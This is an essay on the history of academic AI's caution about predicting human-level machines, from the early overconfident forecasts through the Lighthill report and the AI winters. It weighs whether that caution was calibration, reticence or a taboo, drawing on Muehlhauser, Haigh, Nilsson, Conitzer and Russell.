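# Academic AI's modesty about human-level machines: prudent calibration or costly taboo?

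## How failed predictions made academic AI cautious

Artificial intelligence (AI) became an academic field in 1956, after a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Over the next fifteen years or so, several of its founders told the public that machines would soon match the human mind, but the dates they gave passed without such a machine. From the mid-1970s to about 2010, most academic researchers seldom said when, or whether, there would be human-level AI, meaning a machine able to do most of the intellectual work people can do. Defenders of this modesty norm regard it as ordinary scientific discipline, because nobody had evidence that could support a date. Critics reply that the norm discouraged forecasting altogether, and that because of it almost no one in the field did safety research (work on making advanced AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control) until the capabilities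 had arrived.

Both positions rely on a familiar history in which AI researchers repeatedly promised too much and then lost their funding. Parts of that history are wrong, and correcting them changes what the field had reason to be modest about.

### What the founders predicted

The best-known forecasts come from a banquet speech that Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He wrote it with Allen Newell, and the society's journal published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. The blog Conversable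 Economist reprints all four predictions in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

None of these amounts to human-level AI. Simon made the larger claim separately and without a date, saying that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. His evidence was a program that proved theorems, another that played checkers fairly well, a third that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music somewhat in the style of Palestrina. He warned the audience that there were still very few working examples. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

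Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder then weighing the risks of advanced AI. To explain why able people reasoned from such small programs to the whole mind, he points to two beliefs of the time. Some researchers thought that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect. Some also expected to learn how people think within a matter of years, after which programming a machine to do the same would be a smaller job.

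Simon went further in 1960, with the much-quoted prediction that machines would within twenty years be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser argues that people exaggerate this statement, because Simon went on to apply the economists' doctrine of comparative advantage. He concluded that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest edge, such as work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving and services that depend on meeting face to face. This made his forecast of employment moderate, but his forecast of capability was still about as bold as its reputation. Comparative advantage explains who does which job even when one party is better at all of them, and Simon openly applied the twenty years to what machines could do technologically and the division of labour to what would be profitable. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No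 ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), a column for Communications of the ACM, quotes another of Simon's predictions from the same year, that machines would be able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

Irving John Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave dates more often than anyone else, usually as ranges. Good (1959) guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which puts it between 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that someone would build one within a century, which Good thought only more likely than not. Later quotations tend to omit this condition. Good expected that once such a machine existed, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. The result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem,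 so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever, which is a higher bar than human-level AI. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This hypothesis is called the intelligence explosion. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good proposed founding an association to deal with the dangers. According to Muehlhauser, Good named 1978 as the date in a 1962 paper, thought in 1965 that the machine would more likely than not arrive before the end of the century, and by 1970 expected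 it around 1994, give or take ten years. If the 1959 and 1970 guesses refer to roughly the same event, the expected wait grew from 20 years to 24 in the eleven years between them.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. A 1970 article in Life magazine attributed a more extreme prediction to him, probably wrongly. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years, educate itself to genius level a few months later, and soon after that have incalculable powers. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later still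 called the quotation invented.

Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe the denial. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent much time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach described watching the Stanford robot Shakey hurry from office to office, but the laboratory was changing computers during his visit and never gave a demonstration. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's later account is harder to confirm. He recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record of McCarthy saying anything similar dates from 1977, after the mood had changed.

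The overpromising came from a few famous people, several of whom ran the leading laboratories. The great majority of early AI papers contain no estimate of how fast the field would move. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky both tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic, but Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began attacking the field's methods in 1965. A 1972 poll of computer scientists in or near AI found them divided about dates.

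### The reports of 1966 and 1973

Machine translation, which had drawn a good deal of military money, suffered first. In 1966, a committee reviewing its progress for the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA reported that nobody had yet produced machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. American funding for translation projects dried up. The committee had assessed only one application, and the broader verdict came from Britain.

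Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of grant applications in AI, so it asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. After two months of reading and corresponding, Lighthill finished *Artificial Intelligence* in July 1972, and it was published in 1973. The report divides the field into three parts. The first, advanced automation, built machines for definite practical purposes. The second used computers to model the brain and nervous system. The third, which Lighthill called the bridge between them, built robots and programs that imitated general human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye or solving everyday problems, without doing any useful job. Lighthill found respectable achievements in the first two parts, though smaller ones than researchers had hoped for. He found mostly discouragement in the bridge, on which the idea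 of AI as a single subject depended.

Lighthill, a mathematician, singled out one cause, the "combinatorial explosion". A general-purpose program has to consider how the facts it stores might combine, and the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of facts. Ten facts can form about a thousand groups, twenty about a million, and forty about a trillion. Faster computers cannot keep up with that growth. The programs that worked avoided the problem by using detailed human knowledge of one narrow subject to rule out most combinations in advance, which made them less general. A general-purpose problem solver, which Lighthill called the field's coveted long-term goal, therefore seemed "as remote as ever".

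Lighthill also wrote that publicised claims had gone beyond what most workers in the field expected, and had embarrassed most of them when they failed. Inflated predictions were still being made in 1972, when able and respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill suggested comparing such predictions with how earlier ones had turned out. He reported that most people who studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems in the twentieth century, and he declined to speculate about anything later.

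The report's effect on funding is less clear than its fame suggests. According to one history that Muehlhauser cites, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Haigh adds that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's controversial laboratory at Edinburgh, and doubts that the report caused a collapse abroad. American funding changed at the same time for another reason. Congress was worried during the Vietnam years about military influence in universities, and it barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), from paying for work without a direct military use.

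All the histories Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s, if not before, most researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be and to guard against optimistic predictions. New results in the theory of computation showed that many of AI's test problems belonged to a class with no known fast general method. In 1974 the inventor Danny Hillis found the MIT laboratory growing explosively and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. By the time he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the methods behind the early demonstrations had failed on larger problems. The evidence for this change in expectations is largely recollections and histories built on them, but it comes from several people who disagree about much else.

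### Expert systems and the warning of 1984

Lighthill had praised DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. It worked because its builders had given it a great deal of knowledge about chemistry. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the project, and his students turned this approach into a general method for building expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules from human specialists to a narrow task. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialists, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases, and went back to the specialists whenever the program made a mistake.

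Expert systems became a business in the early 1980s, as Haigh recounts in a second column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). Promoters usually pointed to XCON, also known as R1, which began with 480 rules and worked out how to configure the computers that customers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation. The company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers in 1981, and Feigenbaum campaigned for an American answer. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, with self-driving military vehicles among its goals. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988.

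At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel whose transcript appeared as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). McDermott described deep unease among people who had been in the field for more than about four years, and outlined a worst case for the next five. Strategic Computing would fail because its vehicles did not run, the Japanese government would give up, every startup would go out of business, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rush to rename their projects. McDermott said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. The phrase now means any period of reduced funding, interest and prestige for AI research. McDermott thought the scenario unlikely but wanted the field to prevent it "by disciplining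 ourselves and educating the public".

The panelists disagreed about what was wrong. Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that ten years would be enough, but he now conceded that even fifty might be too few. His main complaint, though, was that expectations had sunk too low. He said the AI community had forgotten that it was there to do science, and he worried that newcomers would think a doctorate meant building another expert system. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, XCON's designer, doubted that disappointed customers would cut off research money and thought they would just become better informed. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State hoped for a gentle "AI dusk". Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for Science, urged researchers to address the public's fears as well as its hopes. An audience member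 who worked for a large company said that its AI group was already trying to drop the term "AI".

Drew McDermott asked the panel about business and military customers, the press and the funding agencies, but not about when human-level AI might arrive. He wanted discipline in claims about systems on sale or under contract, to avoid a loss of support for research.

The loss came anyway. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new ones to maintain the rules, and by 1989 Digital Equipment employed 59 technical staff to do this. Ted Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) lists the technical faults that customers discovered: the programs became unreliable at the edge of their knowledge, lacked common sense, could not learn and handled uncertain information badly. The makers of special AI workstations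 lost their market to cheaper general-purpose machines. Haigh said in the 2023 lecture *Artificial Intelligence* that McDermott's whole scenario had come true by 1989. That slightly overstates the collapse, since some of the leading expert-system firms survived until larger companies bought them in the late 1990s, but McDermott's scenario was still a good forecast by a specialist about his own field.

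### One period of overpromising, not several

Two revisions, one about the winters and one about the promises, undermine the usual history of AI as a cycle. In that history, researchers promise human intelligence, fail, go through a winter, recover and promise it again. The first winter lasts from about 1974 to 1980, and the second begins in the late 1980s. Senator's 2026 account still has two winters.

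Haigh argues that the first AI winter never happened. Membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241. It then grew to 3,500 over the next five years, the supposed worst of the winter. By then one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART, while the ACM as a whole had grown by less than half since 1969. Nearly a thousand people registered for the international AI conference of 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books. Haigh suggests that the memory of a winter comes from a few elite laboratories that had relied on generous, loosely supervised military contracts, and whose members later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs.

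Membership counts measure interest, only one of the things an AI winter is supposed to reduce. They do not show funding per researcher, and they do not cover Britain, where the cuts were real. AI did lose prestige. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, worked on AI, but after Simon and Newell shared the award in 1975, nobody in the field won it again until 1994. Still, the research community nearly tripled in five years, so it was not in general collapse, and at least one other historian of the field, Nils Nilsson, called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes".

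In the later slump, attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 until about 1999. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the height of the boom, and no one won a Turing Award for work in AI from 1995 to 2010. Haigh describes two decades of winter, at least in the United States and Britain, but in South Korea, AI publications and funding rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

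In the other revision, Muehlhauser argues that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the next few decades, and the excitement of the early 1980s was about narrow, profitable products. For example, a 1982 Fortune article opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but spent most of its length on how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. It quoted Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, worrying that romantic expectations would again lead to disappointment. In a collection of 65 dated forecasts of human-level AI or something close to it, only three date from between 1971 and 1992. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power towards estimates of what the brain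 uses, and none drew in any obvious way on expert systems.

The collection is weak evidence, because contractors for a single organisation with close ties to some of the forecasters assembled it from whatever they could find, and Muehlhauser found forecasts they had missed. The 1980s also had more ambitious projects than XCON. Douglas Lenat's Cyc, which began in 1983, aimed to record enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading. But Winston and McDermott, both leading figures in the field, were publicly asking for restraint at the height of the boom, whereas the leading figures of twenty years earlier had made the predictions themselves.

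The field overpromised human-level AI only during roughly its first seventeen years. In the 1980s it oversold a technology for automating narrow expertise, which was a separate mistake with different evidence against it. Researchers had grown careful about human-level AI by the mid-1970s, while their numbers were rising fast, so the great slump cannot have started their caution. The failed forecasts started it, and the collapse of the expert-system market a decade later gave researchers a financial reason to stay cautious.

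### The modesty norm in the 1990s

By the 1990s the norm of caution affected which problems researchers chose and what they called their work, as well as what they predicted. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997: "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." Brooks saw a retreat into specialised subproblems instead. Sponsors favoured particular applications, such as understanding images or planning, over general approaches. Senator recalls that applicants avoided the term "AI" in grant proposals and wrote of decision support or optimisation. Companies that had sold expert systems now sold much the same rules under the name "business logic". Neural network researchers, whose work the leading AI textbooks of the 1980s had left out, mostly called it machine learning or pattern recognition.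 A group at IBM built speech recognition out of statistics and large amounts of text, and did not call it AI.

Universities kept their AI courses and professors, but grants were harder to win and there were fewer openings for doctoral students and young researchers. From 1995 students increasingly learned from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which organised the field around "agents", programs that choose actions likely to achieve given goals under uncertainty. A thermostat counted as an agent of the simplest kind. Researchers could spend their careers improving such programs, and measure the improvement, without ever saying how far the programs were from matching a human mind.

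The norm was unwritten and did not apply outside universities. Eighteen of the 65 forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and argued about the arrival of superhuman machines on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat.

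## Calibration, reticence or taboo: which does the evidence show?

Nobody wrote the modesty norm down, so anyone who defends or criticizes it has to infer its purpose from how researchers behaved. Some defenders say the field was well calibrated and others say it was properly reticent, often treating the two as the same. Critics say human-level AI was a taboo. These are three different claims, and none of them fits the whole field throughout the period from the mid-1970s to about 2010.

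### Definitions, and a score for forecasts

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, because a single event either happens or does not. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In a town where it rains one day in five, someone who forecasts a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts do not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

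The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, grades each forecast separately:

(stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. If the event happens, they score 0.81 and 0.25 respectively. If it does not, they score 0.01 and 0.25. The 10% forecast is therefore 0.24 better when the event does not happen and 0.56 worse when it does, and the two forecasters do equally well on average if the real chance is 30%. For any event with a chance below 30%, 50% is a worse forecast than 10%, even though "fifty-fifty" can sound like a neutral way of admitting ignorance.

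The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p should expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Raising the number to impress a sponsor or lowering it to keep the respect of colleagues therefore makes the expected score worse.

A researcher who states no probability cannot be scored, and so is neither well nor badly calibrated. This includes researchers who say that human-level AI is a long way off but give no number or date. A field that avoided forecasts may have had good reasons, but it cannot be called well calibrated.

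Reticence means holding back a claim because the evidence seems too weak to publish. Since evidence is the only reason, a reticent researcher is as unwilling to publish an unsupported claim that something will not happen as one that it will, and speaks up when the evidence improves. Such a researcher may well share a guess privately.

A taboo is a norm under which people lose standing for raising a subject, however good their argument is. An author who publishes a bad proof also loses some respect, but this is ordinary scientific criticism because the loss depends on the quality of the work. Under a taboo, a good argument damages its author's standing about as much as a bad one. This is hard to observe, because people who fear losing standing do not make the arguments.

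### Three comparisons that could reveal a taboo

A reticent researcher and an intimidated one look the same from the outside. Three comparisons can help tell them apart, though each has a weakness.

One test is whether the field treats confident denials and confident affirmations alike. "Machines will never match people" needs evidence just as "machines will match people in twenty years" does, so a reticent field would discourage both. If only people who make the second kind of claim lose standing, weak evidence can't be the whole explanation. The rest need not be a taboo, since most researchers may simply believe the denial and so seldom ask for proof of it.

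Another comparison is between secure senior people and juniors. A retired professor and a doctoral student have the same evidence about machines, but the student has much more to lose by speaking. If professors speak freely and students do not, the likely reason is that risk. However, senior people also belong to an older generation that may have entered the field with different aims, which could also explain the difference.

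The remaining comparison is between private or anonymous views and published ones. A gap between them is weaker evidence of a taboo than it seems, because reticent people also have hunches they do not publish. The reasons people give in private distinguish reticence, where they withhold a claim because they could not defend it in print, from a taboo, where they could defend it but fear losing a grant.

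### The testimony for a taboo

The best-known complaint comes from Nils Nilsson of Stanford, who worked on the robot Shakey and later served as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Nilsson wrote that concern for "respectability" had a "stultifying effect" on some AI researchers. He heard colleagues say that critics used to attack AI for its showiness, and that now the field had made solid progress, it should not risk its good name. He thought one result was that researchers concentrated on aids to human thought and neglected attempts to mechanise human-level intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted the passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), adding that Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Patrick Winston had made similar complaints. Santilli, who reprints Bostrom's page on a personal website, says more crudely that researchers feared being taken for cranks.

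This is evidence of a taboo, because the colleagues Nilsson describes were worried about their reputation rather than the strength of any argument. But he was speaking of "some" researchers, and elsewhere he explained the same retreat differently. *Routes to the Summit*, a talk he gave about fifty years into the field's history, compares AI to climbing an unconquered peak. After the easy early pitches, some climbers gave up the summit because they thought it nobler to use their equipment to help people along the way. Then the equipment improved so much that more of them left for "green valleys", meaning problems in biology, business and defence that had little to do with the summit. In this version, the researchers leave because they have found useful work that they can finish, not because they are afraid.

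An AI researcher who works on scheduling telescope observations or predicting which customers will repay a loan has no claim about human-level AI to hold back. In a set of lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) wrote that AI as an industrial technology with limited goals had appeared in the 1970s. He doubted that much of this work lay on any path to human-level AI, and added that "the researchers don't claim it". Some of the silence that critics attribute to a taboo was therefore just specialisation, although fear for their reputations could have influenced what people chose to specialise in.

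Money could also have influenced researchers. In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology at Edinburgh, traces the history of AI's promises and funding since 1955. He recounts that investors wanted industrial benefits or military applications and did not care about artificial brains. A researcher who drops a grand aim because no sponsor will pay for it is not obeying a taboo, though the published record looks the same either way.

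Rodney Brooks's remark that nobody talked any more about replicating the full range of human intelligence does not explain why they had stopped, though it is often quoted as a sign of a taboo. As Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM, Brooks thought that traditional AI had stalled, and wanted to revive the field by building robots that behaved intelligently without an elaborate internal model of the world, as insects do. Saying that everyone else had retreated into subproblems helped his case. Haigh's column also gives a franker example of modesty from 1994, when, as a student, he helped write a profile of the AI group at Manchester University. Its professor, David Brée, described AI as mostly "thrashing around" with perhaps three islands of success. Brée seems to have given this low estimate of his field because he believed it.

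The renamed projects of the 1990s are good evidence of a stigma, but it was attached to the word "AI". A company that relabelled its expert system as "business logic" did so to keep selling it, not to conceal an opinion about human-level AI. The avoidance of neural networks was a separate prejudice against one method. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, then at Duke University, does, however, connect the renaming with human-level AI. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he writes that researchers wanted respect and "learned to be careful", and that even most of those who kept the name "AI" moved to narrower problems.

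Conitzer gives several reasons for that move, and only one of them concerns reputation. The narrow problems seemed to be real obstacles on the way to AI, they were hard enough to be interesting, and solving them often did some good. He also thought researchers had honest grounds for doubting long-range forecasts. Most of the field had dismissed the work that led to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, until a few persistent people produced striking results with it. If specialists could be so wrong about the next few years, he argued, no one could forecast to the end of the century. Going back the same number of years would take us to before Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which founded the theory of computing. This is an argument for reticence, but the same essay also contains the best first-hand description of a taboo.

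### Denials and affirmations

That description concerns the AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix in 2016, where Bostrom spoke about machines that broadly exceed human abilities. Conitzer saw a number of researchers complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. Others called for an open mind, but Conitzer saw none of them endorse the ideas. In a panel after the talk, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew supportive laughter when he pointed out that the talk had contained no data, though he readily admitted that this lack was inherent in the problem. According to Conitzer, the prevailing attitude was that researchers must avoid "at all costs" anything that looks like unsubstantiated hype or lies outside science.

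Etzioni's admission matters because an audience that respects only speakers with data rules out any subject on which no speaker could have data, however good the argument. But the organisers did invite Bostrom, and some of the response was ordinary scientific questioning. Thomas Dietterich, the association's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if people had greeted the discovery of DNA's structure by discussing only how to abuse it. Conitzer thought this an excellent point but noted that it also gives a reason for concern, since there must be some risks that nobody has thought of yet.

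The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running Stanford project, periodically convenes specialists to assess the field. Its 2016 report, written by 17 experts, says that a race of superhuman robots is not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading textbook, objected in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from a 2019 book. He wrote that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly taken the view that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He said the report gave no arguments or evidence, and he could not imagine what evidence would show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He attributed the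 statement to "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against what looked like attacks.

Russell somewhat overstates what the panel wrote. The panel's sentence includes the word "probably", and a "race of superhuman robots" is a more colourful idea than a machine that can do most intellectual work, so a reader could accept the sentence and still expect human-level AI. But Russell is right that such a claim needs support. The panel offered none, only months after an audience in the same field had laughed at a speaker for having no data.

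The denial does not seem to have done anyone much harm. The panel's chairman, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, later chaired the study's standing committee, served as president of the international robot-soccer federation, and became chief scientist of Sony AI. Almost ten years later, Stone (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence: Looking Forward 15 Years*, wrote that he still stood by the report's words. However, he quoted the sentence as ending at "on the horizon", without the clause about possibility. The shorter version is a claim about timing, which is much easier to defend. In another confident denial, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2017) wrote that human-level AI was "still a pipe dream" that might arrive one day, but certainly not in the foreseeable future. Neither she nor the panel was reticent, and neither gave a probability that anyone could score.

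So by 2016 the penalties were unequal. Russell adds that he had read or heard dozens of weak arguments for ignoring advanced AI, some at conferences. One was that calculators beat people at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Russell is partisan, but Conitzer, who is not very partisan, describes the same climate.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers an explanation that does not require a taboo. In a 2009 podcast, he said that superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. He looked back on this with regret in *On being wrong about AI* (2023), concluding that he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change and not on those who said it would not happen. A whole field could make that mistake without punishing anyone. But Aaronson also says that anyone who names a particular way the world might change radically will meet ridicule as well as disagreement,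 and that the ridicule is what stings. By 2023, people convinced that AI would bring disaster were also mocking him for his old caution.

Russell's complaint is awkward for critics of the modesty norm. If the 2016 report was the first time serious AI researchers publicly called human-level AI impossible, then for the previous forty years they had held back the strongest denial as well as the strongest affirmation, as a reticent field would. The restraint was not perfectly even, because it was always acceptable to say that human-level AI would not come soon, as most of James Lighthill's correspondents did in 1972. But the clearest evidence of one-sided penalties dates from after 2010, when machines were improving quickly, and it concerns superintelligence and its dangers more than human-level AI.

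### Who spoke openly

Some eminent researchers discussed human-level AI throughout the period in the field's own magazine, published by the AAAI. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described the field's original goal as programs with the general problem-solving abilities of people, and traced the shift towards "performance programs" with highly specialised skills. He argued that AI was beginning to move back towards general competence, where humanlike programs would use the specialised ones as tools. Around the turn of the millennium, in a talk announced as *AI Rising*, he asked whether the lessons of AI's first fifty years were enough to produce human-level AI in the next fifty.

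Nilsson returned to the subject in the magazine in 2005, under the title "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He evidently expected some readers to think it unserious. His criterion for real human-level AI was that most of the tasks people do for pay could be automated. He wanted a general system with modest built-in abilities that could be taught thousands of jobs, rather than a separate system built for each one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) calls this the employment test and ranks it as harder than another proposed criterion, a robot that enrols at a university and earns a degree. The employment test is also harder to pass than a test of most intellectual work, because paid work includes a great deal of physical labour. In a Stanford lecture on the topic, Nilsson drew examples from a government list of more than 1,500 jobs, including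 paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor.

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, the slides for that lecture, Nilsson (2008) goes on to list the sciences and industries that were using AI's tools, then states that little work was being done towards human-level AI. The slide ends with the question "Why?" The next slide is a chart, credited to Peter Hart, that plots AI's progress as an age. It compares AI to a 40-year-old diagnostician around 1970 and a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, with two question marks as the date for a ten-year-old child. The joke suggests one answer to Nilsson's question, that the abilities every child has were the hardest to program.

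McCarthy and Minsky also wrote about human-level AI in the magazine during these years. Minsky complained about its neglect in person too, and *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, gives a first-hand account of him doing so at a mathematics meeting. None of these men had to worry about their careers. McCarthy half-admitted this advantage in his notes for a January 1987 interview (McCarthy 1987, in *AI: The Second Wave*). Asked what obstacles AI had needed to overcome to win acceptance as a science, he answered that the field had to make some progress, "but also some of us had to develop white hair". In the 2004 slides he wrote that the research he wanted would need someone young and independent of the fashions in AI.

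A taboo would produce this pattern, in which secure people speak and complain that others do not, but so would a difference between generations. The founders entered the field when, as McCarthy put it, all the early workers took human level as the goal, and they may have kept talking about it because it was still their goal. Separating the two explanations would require evidence on whether junior researchers lost a post, a grant or a publication because they raised the subject with a decent argument. Conitzer and Aaronson both describe disapproval and ridicule, but neither describes such a case.

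Less eminent people did hold meetings on the subject towards the end of the period. John Laird and Pat Langley ran workshops on how to measure progress towards human-level AI in Ann Arbor in late 2008 and in Tempe in early 2009, and the AAAI itself convened a panel on AI's long-term future at about the same time. Another workshop, in Knoxville in October 2009, tried to draw up a roadmap. Its results appeared in the AAAI's magazine as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). The twelve authors aimed for a system that could match people across the full range of intellectual abilities, and based their milestones on the stages of a child's development. They acknowledged that most of the field had turned to narrower goals, but said that a "steady stream" of researchers had pursued the original one since the 1950s.

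Adams and colleagues identified the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results as the greatest obstacle apart from technical difficulties. They did not mention hostility, but this proves little, since it might have been unwise to complain about colleagues in the colleagues' own magazine. The group did by then have a separate name for its subject, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its own conference. Still, a field that prints a roadmap to human-level AI in its official magazine does not have a taboo in the full sense. At most, it is cool enough toward the subject to make it unattractive to people with careers to build.

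### Private and published views

Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the United Kingdom between 2017 and 2019. The thesis does not name them, which should have made it easier for them to be candid. They said that hype could harm their research, because the public would expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate their promises slightly to convince investors and secure funds. Galanos distinguishes "romantic" researchers, who want to advance AI as a science in the traditional way, from those who treat hype as an opportunity and tailor their proposals to government strategies.

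Galanos found that researchers promised a little more in public than they privately thought they could deliver. If a taboo had been forcing them to understate their expectations, their private views should have been bolder than their public ones. The finding is evidence against the idea that researchers habitually said less than they believed. It is not conclusive, because the promises concerned fundable projects and not human-level AI, and the interviews took place after the modesty norm had weakened. Researchers adjusted their claims to their audience, overstating them to sponsors and, if Nilsson is right, understating them to their peers.

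AI researchers' published ambitions may have differed from their private ones more than their published forecasts did. Brooks wrote in 2018 that human-level intelligence had probably attracted most researchers into AI for its first sixty years, though by his own earlier account nobody talked about it during part of that time. He said they had not succeeded because the goal was hard. If he is right, many researchers held the aim but left it out of their papers. A few have since said that they hid it deliberately. But leaving out an aim does not amount to suppressing a forecast, and it can be reasonable. A physicist who hopes to find a theory of everything need not mention it in a paper about magnets.

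Survey answers do not suggest much hidden optimism either. When Etzioni surveyed members of the AAAI after Bostrom's book came out, about a quarter said superintelligence would never happen, as BioEdge reported. Many researchers in 2016 appear to have said little about the subject because they thought the idea had no merit.

### McCarthy's "five to 500 years"

McCarthy's best-known estimate is the hardest case to classify. In the 1987 interview notes, he wrote that when people asked how long it would be before programs had human-level intelligence, he could "only say between 5 and 500 years". The 2004 slides have nearly the same words. The answer could be an honest statement of great uncertainty or a witty way of refusing to answer.

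McCarthy had not always been so careful. According to Hot Air's *When is the Singularity?* (2016), he told his Pentagon funders in the early 1960s that building a machine with human-level intelligence would take just a decade. By 1978 he was saying that AI would need "1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays" and three-tenths of a Manhattan Project, a remark Guillén Torres quotes in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*. The joke implies that human-level AI depends on a few fundamental ideas that nobody has had yet. If so, its date depends on when the right people come along and cannot be predicted from trends in computing power. McCarthy gave the same reason in 1987, when he wrote that some of the conceptual problems had not even been formulated, and that a hundred years had passed between Gregor Mendel's work on heredity and the discovery of the genetic code.

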